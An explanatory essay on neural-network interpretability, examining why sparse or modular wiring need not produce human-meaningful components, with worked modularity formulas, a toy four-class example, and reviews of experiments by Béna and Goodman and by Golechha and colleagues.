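# Why sparse or modular wiring does not guarantee human-meaningful components

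## What sparse, modular and human-meaningful mean, and why they can come apart

An artificial neural network is a program that computes with many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit takes numbers from units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Trained networks are hard to understand because nobody picks the individual weights and, in an ordinary (dense) network, nearly all of them are nonzero, so every unit depends a little on everything before it. Some researchers therefore train or prune networks so that few connections remain, or so that the connections fall into separate groups. They hope that a person will then be able to state what each part does.

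The word "modular" covers several different properties. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no agreed definition across the fields that use it. They distinguish modular models, whose architectures consist of identifiable parts, from modular tasks, which break down into sub-tasks. A modular model can be used for a task that isn't modular, and a modular task can be done by a model that isn't. Even when both are modular, the parts of the model need not match the sub-tasks.

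### Measuring the wiring

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall inside groups of units rather than between them. Simply counting the connections between groups is a poor measure of it. In 2006 Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, pointed out that anyone can bring that count to zero by putting every unit in one big group, which is no division at all. Newman's remedy was to compare the wiring with chance. For a network whose connections have a direction, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, write the resulting measure as

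$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

Here $M$ is the total number of connections. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a connection runs between units $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. $P_{ij}$ is the probability of that connection after randomly reshuffling all the connections while keeping each unit's number of connections the same. $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 when the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count. $Q$ is therefore the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected there after random reshuffling.

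Suppose a network has 200 connections and two equal groups. About 100 of the connections would fall inside the groups by chance. If all 200 do, the modularity is $Q = (200-100)/200 = 0.5$; if 150 do, $Q = 0.25$; if 100 do, $Q = 0$. With $g$ equal groups the maximum is $1 - 1/g$, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten, so a $Q$ of 0.45 is 90% of the maximum for two groups but only half the maximum for ten.

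Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. In the sparsest language models of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Sparsity and structural modularity can vary separately. Delete nine tenths of a network's connections at random and it becomes much sparser, while $Q$ for any grouping fixed beforehand stays about where it was. (A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, also goes by the name "sparse". But nearly all its weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count it as dense.)

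Both quantities depend only on which connections exist. To compute them one never has to run the network on an input.

### Measuring what the parts do

Functional specialization is the degree to which a part of a network carries out one sub-task and is not needed for others. Measuring it requires running the network, usually with ablation, which removes a part's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Ablating a specialized part ruins one sub-task and leaves the others intact. Béna and Goodman, drawing on Fodor's account of modules, add that a functional module responds only to certain kinds of input and has restricted access to information outside itself.

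A circuit is a small set of units and connections that can reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the activations everywhere else come from a corrupted input. According to the survey, a circuit in practice is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

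Single units are often hard to describe. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* shows a unit in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by having features share units. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a cat". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents the core of this explanation as a pigeonhole argument: when there are more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit.

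*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing extra features causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemantic units, though. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such units arose even though the network had enough units for every feature.

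People want components to be human-meaningful, not just sparse or modular. A component is human-meaningful if its job can be stated in a short description that predicts when the component matters and what changes if someone removes it. Prediction matters as much as brevity, because a short description that predicts nothing only names the component.

### Why few connections should help

Constraining a network's wiring can make it easier to study. Two dense layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them, so to explain one unit in the later layer, a researcher has to consider 1,000 inputs at once. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is kept, the average unit has a single input, and a researcher can trace what it does by following a few connections. Dividing the units into groups with few connections between them helps in a similar way. One group can affect another only through those connections,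 so a researcher can study the groups one at a time.

Sparse wiring may also reduce superposition. To spread a feature over fifty units, a network needs connections to write to those units and later read from them. Gao and colleagues reason that when each unit can read from and write to only a few places, training has less scope to spread a concept over many units, or to use more units for it than it needs. If so, sparse wiring would make the units themselves easier to interpret, as well as leaving fewer connections to trace.

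The strongest reason for hope so far is that Gao and colleagues' sparse language models contain circuits that people can read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in such models and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

But both arguments limit only how many things a unit can combine, not which things. A unit that responds to "cat or car" needs just two incoming connections, one from a unit for cats and one from a unit for cars. A sparsity constraint rules this unit out only if it removes one of those connections. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

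### Four classes and two modules

A network can be modular without its modules being human-meaningful. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cat, dog, car and truck could have two modules with no connections between them. Each module receives the photograph and outputs one bit, and a small readout determines the class from the two bits. Module A outputs 1 for cats and cars and 0 for dogs and trucks. Module B outputs 1 for cats and trucks and 0 for dogs and cars.

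| Class | Module A | Module B | Do the bits agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | yes |
| dog | 0 | 0 | yes |
| car | 1 | 0 | no |
| truck | 0 | 1 | no |

Each class has its own pair of bits, so the network can reach 100% accuracy. Its structure is also highly modular. If the two modules have the same number of connections, $Q$ for this split is 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups.

To a person, the obvious way to divide these four classes is into animals and non-animals. The network represents this distinction only in the combination of the two modules' bits, which agree exactly when the photograph shows an animal. Neither bit alone carries any information about it. If the four classes are equally common and module A outputs 1, the photograph is a cat half the time and a car half the time, so the probability of an animal is still 50%. The same is true of module B.

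Ablation results are easy to misread. If we replace module A's output with a random bit, B still outputs 1 for a photograph of a cat, which leaves cat and truck as candidates, and the random bit picks the right one half the time. The same is true of the other three classes, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50% on every class. Module A looks like a general-purpose part because ablating it affects every class equally.

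Zero ablation gives a different result. Fixing A's output at 0 leaves accuracy at 100% on dogs and trucks, for which A already output 0. But the network now classifies cats as trucks and cars as dogs, so accuracy on both falls to zero, and A looks like a specialist in cats and cars. If training had swapped the 0 and the 1 in A's output and adjusted the readout to match, the network would do the same thing, but A would look like a specialist in dogs and trucks.

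Now suppose we train a second network with exactly the same wiring, and its modules are large enough to learn any split of the four classes. This network keeps module A but replaces B with a module V, which outputs 1 for cats and dogs and 0 for cars and trucks. Each class still has a distinct pair of bits, so the network can still reach 100%. Unlike B, V has a human-meaningful role, which is to separate animals from vehicles. Yet $Q$, the weight sparsity, and every other measure that depends only on where connections run are the same for both networks, so none of them can be used to determine which network has the animal-against-vehicle module.

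The weights have different values in the two networks, so a measure that took those values into account could be used to distinguish the networks, but not to determine which one has the meaningful module. If the photographs were replaced with four abstract symbols, the same network, with identical weights, would have an "animal" module or lack one depending on what each symbol stood for. The meaning comes from outside the network, from the relation between the inputs and what people care about.

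Even ablation does not distinguish the networks if a researcher measures only accuracy per class, because randomizing V again lowers accuracy on every class to 50%. Counting errors by sub-task shows the difference. In the network with A and B, randomizing either module reduces the choice between animal and vehicle to chance. In the network with A and V, randomizing V does the same, but randomizing A leaves that choice perfect, so the network may label a cat as a dog but never as a car. A researcher will find this difference only if they think to score "animal or vehicle" as a sub-task.

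Researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that the map alone was not enough to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. They use a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, which separates what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. For example, a cash register computes sums, its algorithm may work in decimal or binary, and either algorithm can run on gears or silicon. Structural modularity is a property of the physical parts.

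### Would training ever produce such odd splits?

The four-class network is contrived. A natural objection is that real training would not produce a category like "cat or car", because cats look more like dogs than like cars, so "animal" should be the easier split to learn.

In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a string of bits and trained a learner for each bit. One of their tasks was to pronounce English words letter by letter. An earlier system had used a code whose bits had human meanings. With a separate decision tree for each bit, that code got 66.7% of letters right, while a longer code whose bits split the classes without regard to meaning got 74.3%. With neural networks, the figures were 71.5% and 74.9%. Randomly reassigning the bit strings to the classes five times made no significant difference,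 with scores ranging from 73.3% to 73.8%.

So learners can handle meaningless splits well, and a system built on them can outperform one built on meaningful splits. This result is limited, however, because the experimenters chose the splits and the gain came from redundancy, not from the splits being meaningless. Codewords that differ in many bits can still be told apart when a few bits are wrong.

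Arbitrary splits also require larger models, at least with decision trees. For the phoneme part of the pronunciation task, a tree that learned one arbitrary bit had 901 leaves on average, compared with 61 for a tree that only had to recognize a single phoneme. A training method that penalizes every connection might therefore push a network towards natural splits. This seems to me the best argument that sparsity could yield meaning as well as small size, but it depends on a fact about the data, that the categories people use are also the ones that take little computation.

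This is probably the best argument that sparsity could make components meaningful to people as well as small, but it rests on the assumption that the categories people use in the data are also the ones that take little computation.

A theorem from a neighbouring field shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. Researchers studying disentangled representations try to recover the independent factors behind a set of data, such as an object's shape, colour and position, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. For any set of two or more independent factors, another set fits the same data equally well. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that, in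 the proof, changing one factor in the first set changes every factor in the second. A representation that separates the factors of one set must therefore mix those of the other.

The four classes show the same problem on a small scale. If they are equally common, "is it an animal?" and "is it a cat or a car?" behave like two independent coin flips. So do "is it a cat or a car?" and "is it a cat or a truck?", so there is no statistical reason to prefer one pair over the other. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that, despite the theorem, real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. A preference for few connections is one candidate assumption, and experiments are needed to find out whether it suits a given task.

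### Three questions to ask of a module

Claims that a network has understandable parts tend to conflate three questions: whether a module matches a sub-task, whether a person can describe the module, and whether that description is true of the full model.

A part of a network matches a sub-task if it is functionally specialized for it. Researchers test this by ablating the part and scoring each sub-task separately. Module V passes this test for "animal or vehicle", and module B fails. The result always depends on which sub-tasks someone chose to list. The matching part doesn't have to be a single unit or a block that stands out in the wiring. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) finds separable functions even where individual units are thoroughly mixed.

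Whether a person can describe a module is a separate question from whether it matches a sub-task. Module A can be loosely described as "cat or car", but only because there are four classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, describing a module that split them evenly and arbitrarily would take a list of 500 names. A module can also match a sub-task that nobody can describe. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might discover an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and a module devoted to that structure would be an example. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a description by checking whether people who have it predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who do not.

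The last question is easy to skip because a good description feels like an explanation. Somebody looking at module A might notice that "cat" and "car" begin with the letter c, while "dog" and "truck" do not. This description is shorter than the list and correct for all four classes. But the network was never given the words, and a photograph of a cow or a candle would show that the description is wrong. Testing a description against the full model means trying inputs outside the original test set, and intervening on the model to see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful to the mechanism, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

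## Two linked modules and a task with a known split

The simplest way to check whether structural modularity produces functional specialization is to train a network on a task with an obvious division of labour. Béna and Goodman designed such a task for a 2021 preprint and expanded the experiment considerably before publishing it in 2025.

Their network has two modules, each of which receives an image of one handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection. The network has to return the second digit if the two digits have the same parity (both even or both odd), and the first digit otherwise. For example, the right answer is 8 for 4 and 8, and 4 for 4 and 7. In the published version, the network also returns the other digit as a second answer.

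Each module can recognize its own digit without help. To determine whether that digit is the answer, it needs only the other digit's parity (even or odd). One bit in each direction is therefore enough, although Béna and Goodman admit that this is somewhat idealized. Sending the digit itself would take about 3.3 bits, since there are ten possible digits.

Both modules are recurrent networks, so the activations of their units at one time step feed into the units at the next. The network runs for two to five steps, which gives the modules time to exchange information. In the main version, each module has its own readout, and the network's answer comes from the readout that produces the largest value. Béna and Goodman chose this arrangement so that the modules would have to communicate through the connections between them rather than through a shared output layer.

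### From cross-connections to Q

Inside a module of $n$ units, every unit connects to every unit, which makes $n^2$ connections. Another $n^2$ connections could run from the first module to the second, and the same number back. Béna and Goodman keep a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between modules in each direction. At $p = 1$ the two modules form one dense network, and at the smallest possible value, $p = 1/n^2$, a single connection runs each way.

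Because the network is so regular, its modularity $Q$ depends only on $p$. There are $2n^2$ connections inside the modules and $2pn^2$ between them, so the share inside is $1/(1+p)$. Every unit has about the same number of connections, so random reshuffling would leave half of them inside. Subtracting the second share from the first gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

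The preprint used modules of 100 units and the published version mostly used modules of 25.

| $p$ | Connections each way, 100-unit modules | Connections each way, 25-unit modules | Share inside modules | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | about 6 | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | about 69 | 90.1% | 0.40 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | about 112 | 84.7% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 625 | 50.0% | 0 |

A $Q$ of 0.40 is 80% of the maximum for two modules. Even then, 1,100 connections run in each direction between the 100-unit modules, although the task requires only one bit.

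### Three measures of specialization

There is no agreed measure of functional specialization, so Béna and Goodman used three and looked at whether they gave the same picture.

For the retrained bottleneck, they froze the trained network and trained a new readout to name one of the digits from a single module's output, passed through a narrow layer. If the readout can name the module's own digit but not the other one, the module is specialized. This measure can detect information that the network never uses, because a new readout could learn to pick up even a faint trace of the other digit in the module's output.

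Weight masks, which Csordás and colleagues had applied to trained networks, act directly on the weights. The experimenter freezes the weights and trains a mask that selects which ones to keep for recognizing one digit and switches off the rest. In a specialized network, the weights kept for each digit lie mostly in one module. However, choosing a subset of many thousands of weights is itself a kind of training, so the masked network may compute the answer in a way that the full network does not.

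The correlation measure needs no retraining. It compares a module's activations across many pairs of images, holding one digit fixed while the other varies. If the activations are more similar than usual when the first digit is fixed, the module responds to that digit. But a module can respond to a digit without contributing to the answer. Béna and Goodman illustrate this with a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that photographing a car's speedometer would tell us little about what makes the car move. The measure could also miss a signal carried by only a few units, because the other units would dominate the correlation.

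The published version keeps the correlations and a form of the retrained readout, now called probing, but replaces the weight masks with ablation. One readout is trained to name both digits from the two modules together, and the experimenters then blank out one module to see which digit's accuracy drops. Because this readout is also newly trained, the ablation measures what information it can get from the modules, which may differ from what the original network relied on.

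To compare the measures, Béna and Goodman put them on one scale. Call the score of module $m$ on digit $k$ $\mathcal{M}(m,k)$, and let $b$ be the score that indicates no link at all, such as the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten digits. Then

$$\bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,k) = \frac{\mathcal{M}(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,0)-\bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,1), \qquad F = \frac{|F^0-F^1|}{2}$$

where 0 and 1 number the two modules and their digits. Suppose a probe on module 0 names that module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 0.94 and 0.50, so $F^0 = 0.44$. If module 1 is its mirror image, $F^1 = -0.44$ and the network's specialization $F$ is 0.44. Two modules that both carry only digit 0 would get $F = 0$, because they do not divide the work. So would two modules that both carry both digits.

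### Specialization rises late

In the preprint's 100-unit networks, Béna and Goodman found specialization on two of the three measures only when $Q$ exceeded about 0.49, which meant removing more than 99% of the possible cross-connections. Networks with a $Q$ of 0.35, where 85% of all connections lie inside the modules, could still show almost no specialization. In the published experiments with 25-unit modules, specialization was also weak even above $Q = 0.4$, then rose sharply on all three measures as $Q$ approached its maximum.

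Specialization increased with $Q$ throughout, so removing cross-connections from such a network tends to make its modules more specialized. But a fairly high $Q$ does not guarantee that the modules are specialized.

The modules mix even though one bit is enough because the training objective doesn't penalize sending more. Training rewards right answers, and a module that has information about both digits is better able to produce them. Béna and Goodman argue that when resources are abundant, nothing pushes a network to save them by dividing up the work.

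Some of the sharpness of the rise comes from $Q$ itself. Cutting the links between two 100-unit modules from 100 each way to one raises $Q$ only from 0.490 to 0.4999. The relationship is clearer when plotted against $p$ on a logarithmic axis. $Q$ also does not determine how much the modules can exchange. At $Q = 0.49$, the larger modules have 100 connections each way and the smaller ones about six. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structural modularity and that they did not systematically try others. $Q$ is still a standard measure in studies of brain wiring, where researchers might well take a value of 0.4 as a sign of distinct functional parts.

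A more serious problem is that the 25-unit networks with the sparsest links were only about 60% accurate, which Béna and Goodman describe as slightly above chance. A network whose modules never communicated could do about as well by always giving the first digit as its first answer and the second digit as its second. Each answer would be right whenever the parities differ (half the time) or the two digits are identical (another tenth). The most specialized networks may therefore have been little more than two separate digit recognizers. Accuracy improved as $p$ increased, but specialization fell.

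The design also makes some specialization inevitable. Each module receives only one digit, so without cross-connections it could not carry information about the other. This weakens the positive result, because the rise towards $Q = 0.5$ comes partly from removing the only route by which the modules could mix. It also makes the negative result stronger, because the modules still became entangled with a moderate number of cross-connections, even though the experimenters had already divided the inputs by sub-task.

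### Task, resources and time

The published version varies many things besides $p$. One set of experiments correlates the two digits, making them equal more often than chance would. Real data is often correlated too, and Béna and Goodman give the example that horses tend to appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones. Strong correlation prevented specialization, because a module that recognizes its own digit then also has a lot of information about the other, whatever the wiring. Specialization was stronger when the inputs were handwritten letters and each module's letters came from a different set, since learning to read one set then helps less with the other.

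Limiting resources encouraged specialization, but which limit mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of cross-connections. It was much weaker when both modules received both digits, and it then depended mainly on module size, emerging once the modules were too small for either to recognize both digits alone. Removing cross-connections does little to encourage specialization in that case, because each module already receives both digits.

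Adding a narrow layer of five units before the output also increased specialization, as did replacing the two competing readouts with a shared one. With competing readouts, one module often made nearly all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. A module that makes every decision has to identify both digits, so it scores as less specialized on all three measures. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context could reasonably count as a division of labour. The measures don't detect it because they cover only the two sub-tasks the experimenters chose, recognizing the first digit and recognizing the second.

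Specialization also changed while the network was running. Béna and Goodman gave each module its own digit but used a shared readout, and measured specialization at every time step. When the images stayed constant and the modules had many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as communication began, then levelled off. When they added fresh noise to the images at each step, specialization kept falling, presumably because each new exchange still carried useful information.

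In another test, the two digits appeared out of the noise at different, random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it, including the module whose own digit had not yet appeared. Once both were visible, each module first specialized in its own digit and then gradually lost that specialization. A researcher who probed one module at three different moments could label it, in turn, a specialist in the other digit, a specialist in its own digit, and a generalist. The changes were faster in networks with more cross-connections.

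### How far a two-digit task generalizes

Béna and Goodman used very small networks and an artificial task. They note that if a fixed notion of specialization already fails in a toy network, it is probably too simple for a brain or a large model, but that the toy may also be too simple for the kind of specialization a richer task would produce. They also used only one way of training and tested only two modules, with boundaries chosen in advance, so they would have missed any specialized group of units that crossed those boundaries.

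One clear counterexample, however small, is enough to refute the claim that structural modularity guarantees specialization. But the threshold of 0.49 applies to two equal modules trained on this task under these conditions, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold in a language model.

Later experiments support the broader finding that the effect of modular wiring depends on other things. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared a single network of 50 recurrent units with two modules of 25 units that had no connections between them. The networks learned to place plants on a dial under one rule, then under another, and then returned to the first. The modular network sent each task to its own module.

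With large initial weights, the two architectures performed alike and had similar internal activity. With small initial weights, activity varied along fewer independent directions. In the modular network, but not the single network, the more similar two tasks were, the more their activity overlapped, and dissimilar tasks produced separate activity. The modular network's recurrent wiring was the same in both conditions, so $Q$ could not have predicted the difference. The cause is less clear. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) caution in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* that changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds.

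A task with separable parts is not enough to make units specialize either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels. Their units responded to a mixture of both channels unless training also penalized mutual information, a measure of how much one group of units' activity reveals about the other's. With that penalty, the networks specialized first in function and then in structure.

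Training can also encourage specialization through how a network uses its modules, without constraining the weights. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and let only the most active one respond to each photograph. Training encouraged a clear choice of module for each photograph and equal use of the four modules, but did not assign classes to modules. The mutual information between a photograph's class and the chosen module was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network and a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules.

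Their ablation results are less striking. In the first of these layers, removing a module lowered accuracy on its own classes by 11.0 percentage points more than on the other classes, compared with 10.6 points in the ordinary network. The difference between the networks was large only in the next layer, at 18.2 points against 6.8. So in the first layer, one measure improved eighteenfold while another barely changed. Béna and Goodman's three measures agreed well in their toy network, but evidently not every pair of measures agrees in larger networks.

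The best counterevidence comes from Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained networks with no preset modules to apply five rules, such as $a+b$ and $ab$, to the same pair of inputs, using a penalty on weight size that drives many weights to zero. They then silenced the weights one at a time to find those that mattered most for each rule. Keeping only the weights for one rule largely preserved performance on that rule and reduced it on the others. The result also held when the inputs were pairs of handwritten digits.

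Shi and colleagues scored how strongly each important weight's influence was concentrated on a single rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. Earlier layers remained more mixed. A penalty that shrinks weights without making them exactly zero worked less well.

So sparsity can promote specialization in a network that isn't divided into modules. But each rule had its own block of outputs, and specialization was strongest in the layer closest to them, so part of the split again came from the design. Shi and colleagues found the specialized subnetworks by testing what each weight does for rules they already knew, a method that requires a list of sub-tasks in advance.

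## A training penalty that produced separate clusters but not specialized ones

Shi and colleagues penalized the size of every weight and let specialized subnetworks form anywhere. A more direct approach is to choose the groups first, then reward the network for keeping its connections inside them. Satvik Golechha and several co-authors tried this, and over a year they changed their minds about what the resulting groups do.

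*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), a workshop paper, reported that groups of units trained this way specialize in particular image labels. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, February 2025) repeated the claim and extended the method to language models. The July 2025 version of that second paper, retitled *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reversed its main conclusion. It reported that the clustered models show no more task specialization than ordinary ones, but do form smaller circuits.

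### Rewarding weight inside blocks

The method relies on a quantity called clusterability, the share of a layer's squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2\,\delta_{g_i g_j}}{\sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ in one layer to unit $j$ in the next, and $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 if the two units belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more. If a layer has two weights of size 3 inside clusters and two of size 1 between clusters, 75% of the total weight is inside clusters, but $C$ is $18/20 = 0.9$.

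Unlike $Q$, clusterability accounts for connection strength and does not subtract the value expected by chance. A layer with no cluster structure therefore has a $C$ of about 0.5 for two equal clusters and 0.25 for four. A high $C$ also does not imply that the weights are sparse. Golechha and colleagues' image network has a layer with 64 units on each side, so four equal clusters leave 1,024 weights inside clusters and 3,072 between them. At $C = 0.99$, all 3,072 could still be nonzero, typically about one seventeenth the size of the weights inside clusters.

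Training then minimizes the prediction loss minus a reward for clusterability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

The sum runs over the layers $u$ that the experimenters want to cluster, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Golechha and colleagues give $\lambda = 40$ in their method description and 20 in their settings list, and say that the results were stable across various values. Both values are large compared with the prediction loss, which is about 2.3 when guessing among ten equally common labels. At $\lambda = 40$, raising $C$ in one layer from 0.25 to 0.99 lowers the objective by almost 30.

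The clusters are arbitrary. The 2024 version trained the network briefly, grouped units that had strong weights between them, and then switched on the reward. Golechha and colleagues later found that a careful choice of starting clusters made no lasting difference, so they cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units before training. These units are neighbours only in the order the computer stores them, and shuffling the hidden units of a fully connected layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output.

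So nothing in the reward refers to a concept. It is the same for photographs of animals, handwritten digits or text, and it depends only on which side of a block boundary a weight falls. If a cluster comes to specialize in ships, that has to come from the prediction loss and the data. (Penalties on connection length, a related idea, leave the groups to form during training.)

Ordinary training doesn't produce such clusters. Golechha and colleagues applied spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong internal connections, to an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. With two clusters, $C$ was only about 0.6, so about 40% of the squared weight crossed between clusters, which is too much for anyone who hopes to study each cluster separately. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) did find that trained networks can be more clustered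 than the same networks with their weights shuffled.

With the reward, the clusters separate almost completely. The 2024 image networks reached a $C$ of 0.99 with four clusters and performed about as well as before. Language models can also acquire the structure after ordinary training. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, for two passes over the training text with different numbers of clusters:

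| Clusters | Chance level of $C$ | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or more clusters, the blocks were no better than chance before fine-tuning, but two passes of fine-tuning were enough to put about 95% of the squared weight inside them. This result, which concerns only the wiring, is the clearest success in the series of papers.

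### Ships, trucks and deer

Golechha and colleagues used two kinds of zero ablation to find out what the clusters do. They switched off all but one cluster to test whether the remaining one is sufficient for a label such as "ship". They also switched off only one cluster to test whether it is necessary.

In the CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, the February version reported that the first cluster was associated with ships, the second with trucks and the fourth with deer. The truck and deer clusters were each necessary and sufficient for their labels. The ship cluster also helped with airplanes and birds, and Golechha and colleagues suggested, as an idea for future work, that all three share a pointed front, such as a nose or beak. One could test this by showing the network a blunt-nosed ship or a pointed object of another class and checking whether the cluster matters as the description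 predicts.

Accuracy for each label is weak evidence for such claims because it does not count false alarms. A cluster could, for example, raise the network's score for "ship" by the same amount for every photograph. If only that cluster is left on, the network answers "ship" every time and gets 100% accuracy on ships. If the cluster is switched off, the score for "ship" may never be the highest, so accuracy on ships falls to zero. The cluster would pass both tests even though it cannot tell a ship from a frog. Counting how often the network labels other things as ships would reveal the problem.

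The other measure, effective circuit size, is the fraction of the model's weights that belong to a label's circuit. To find each circuit, an automated procedure removes connections one after another as long as the network still performs well on that label. The weights that remain form the circuit. Golechha and colleagues treat a smaller circuit as a proxy for interpretability.

On CIFAR-10, the circuits in the unclustered network had on average 61.25% more weights than those in the clustered one, with a range of 33% to 90% across the ten labels. On handwritten digits, they had about 38% more on average, with a range of 8% to 68%.

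The CIFAR-10 circuits were all tiny, at most about 1% of the network. The ten percentages are identical in the 2024 and February 2025 papers, and the July version gives the same average, so the three versions contain only one measurement of this effect. Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size only in simple models because the pruning procedure takes a lot of computation, so there is no corresponding result for their language models.

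### What the controls changed

The circuit-size result always included a comparison with an unclustered network, but the claim that clusters specialize in labels did not, at least for images. The February version showed how accuracy on each label changed when the experimenters switched the four trained clusters on and off. It did not show the same test on four arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network.

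That comparison matters because removing any quarter of a layer is likely to hurt some labels more than others. Rossigneux and Haroun's ordinary network, for example, had a gap of 10.6 percentage points. Uneven damage is therefore evidence that the penalty had an effect only if the clustered network shows more of it than the ordinary one.

After adding tests of non-modular networks in the July version, Golechha and colleagues no longer found that clustering increased specialization. The penalty did separate the clusters, but the uneven accuracies they had attributed to that separation also appeared in the non-modular networks.

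They also reversed their reading of a language-model experiment. They had fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the same Wikipedia text, one with the clusterability reward and one without it. They then tested samples that the intact model predicted correctly, with only one of four clusters left on at a time, and sorted them by a number from one to four, which their main text in February described as the number of clusters a sample needs. Most samples in the clustered model needed only one or two, while many in the ordinary model needed three or four, which looks like a division of labour.

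But an appendix to the same version defines the number differently, as how many clusters fail when all the others are turned off. If the four clusters were perfectly specialized, only one could handle each sample alone, so every sample would score three. In the clustered model, many samples instead scored one, which means any of three clusters could handle them alone. On this definition, the clusters are largely interchangeable for those samples, which is close to the opposite of specialization.

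About 30% of the ordinary model's samples were at four, meaning that no cluster was enough by itself, compared with about 1% of the clustered model's. So the clusters became more self-sufficient, which is easy to mistake for specialization. Four workers who can each do the whole job need one another less than four who each do a quarter of it. In July, Golechha and colleagues reversed their interpretation of the chart, although an appendix kept the old one.

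Each layer of GPT-2 adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole model, so information can bypass a layer that the experimenter has mostly switched off. Some next words are also easy to guess from the immediate context. A cluster can therefore count as sufficient for a word that the model would have predicted with all four clusters off.

A day after posting the July revision, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 preprint. They wrote in the withdrawal notice that some of the preprint's interpretations were incorrect and that in further experiments "the techniques did not scale well", and they referred readers to the revised paper for corrected results. They did not specify which techniques, but separating the weights of a somewhat larger model was presumably not the problem, since Pythia-70m reached high clusterability. The workshop listing still has the original abstract,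 with its claim of different, disjoint and smaller circuits.

### An independent test with mixed results

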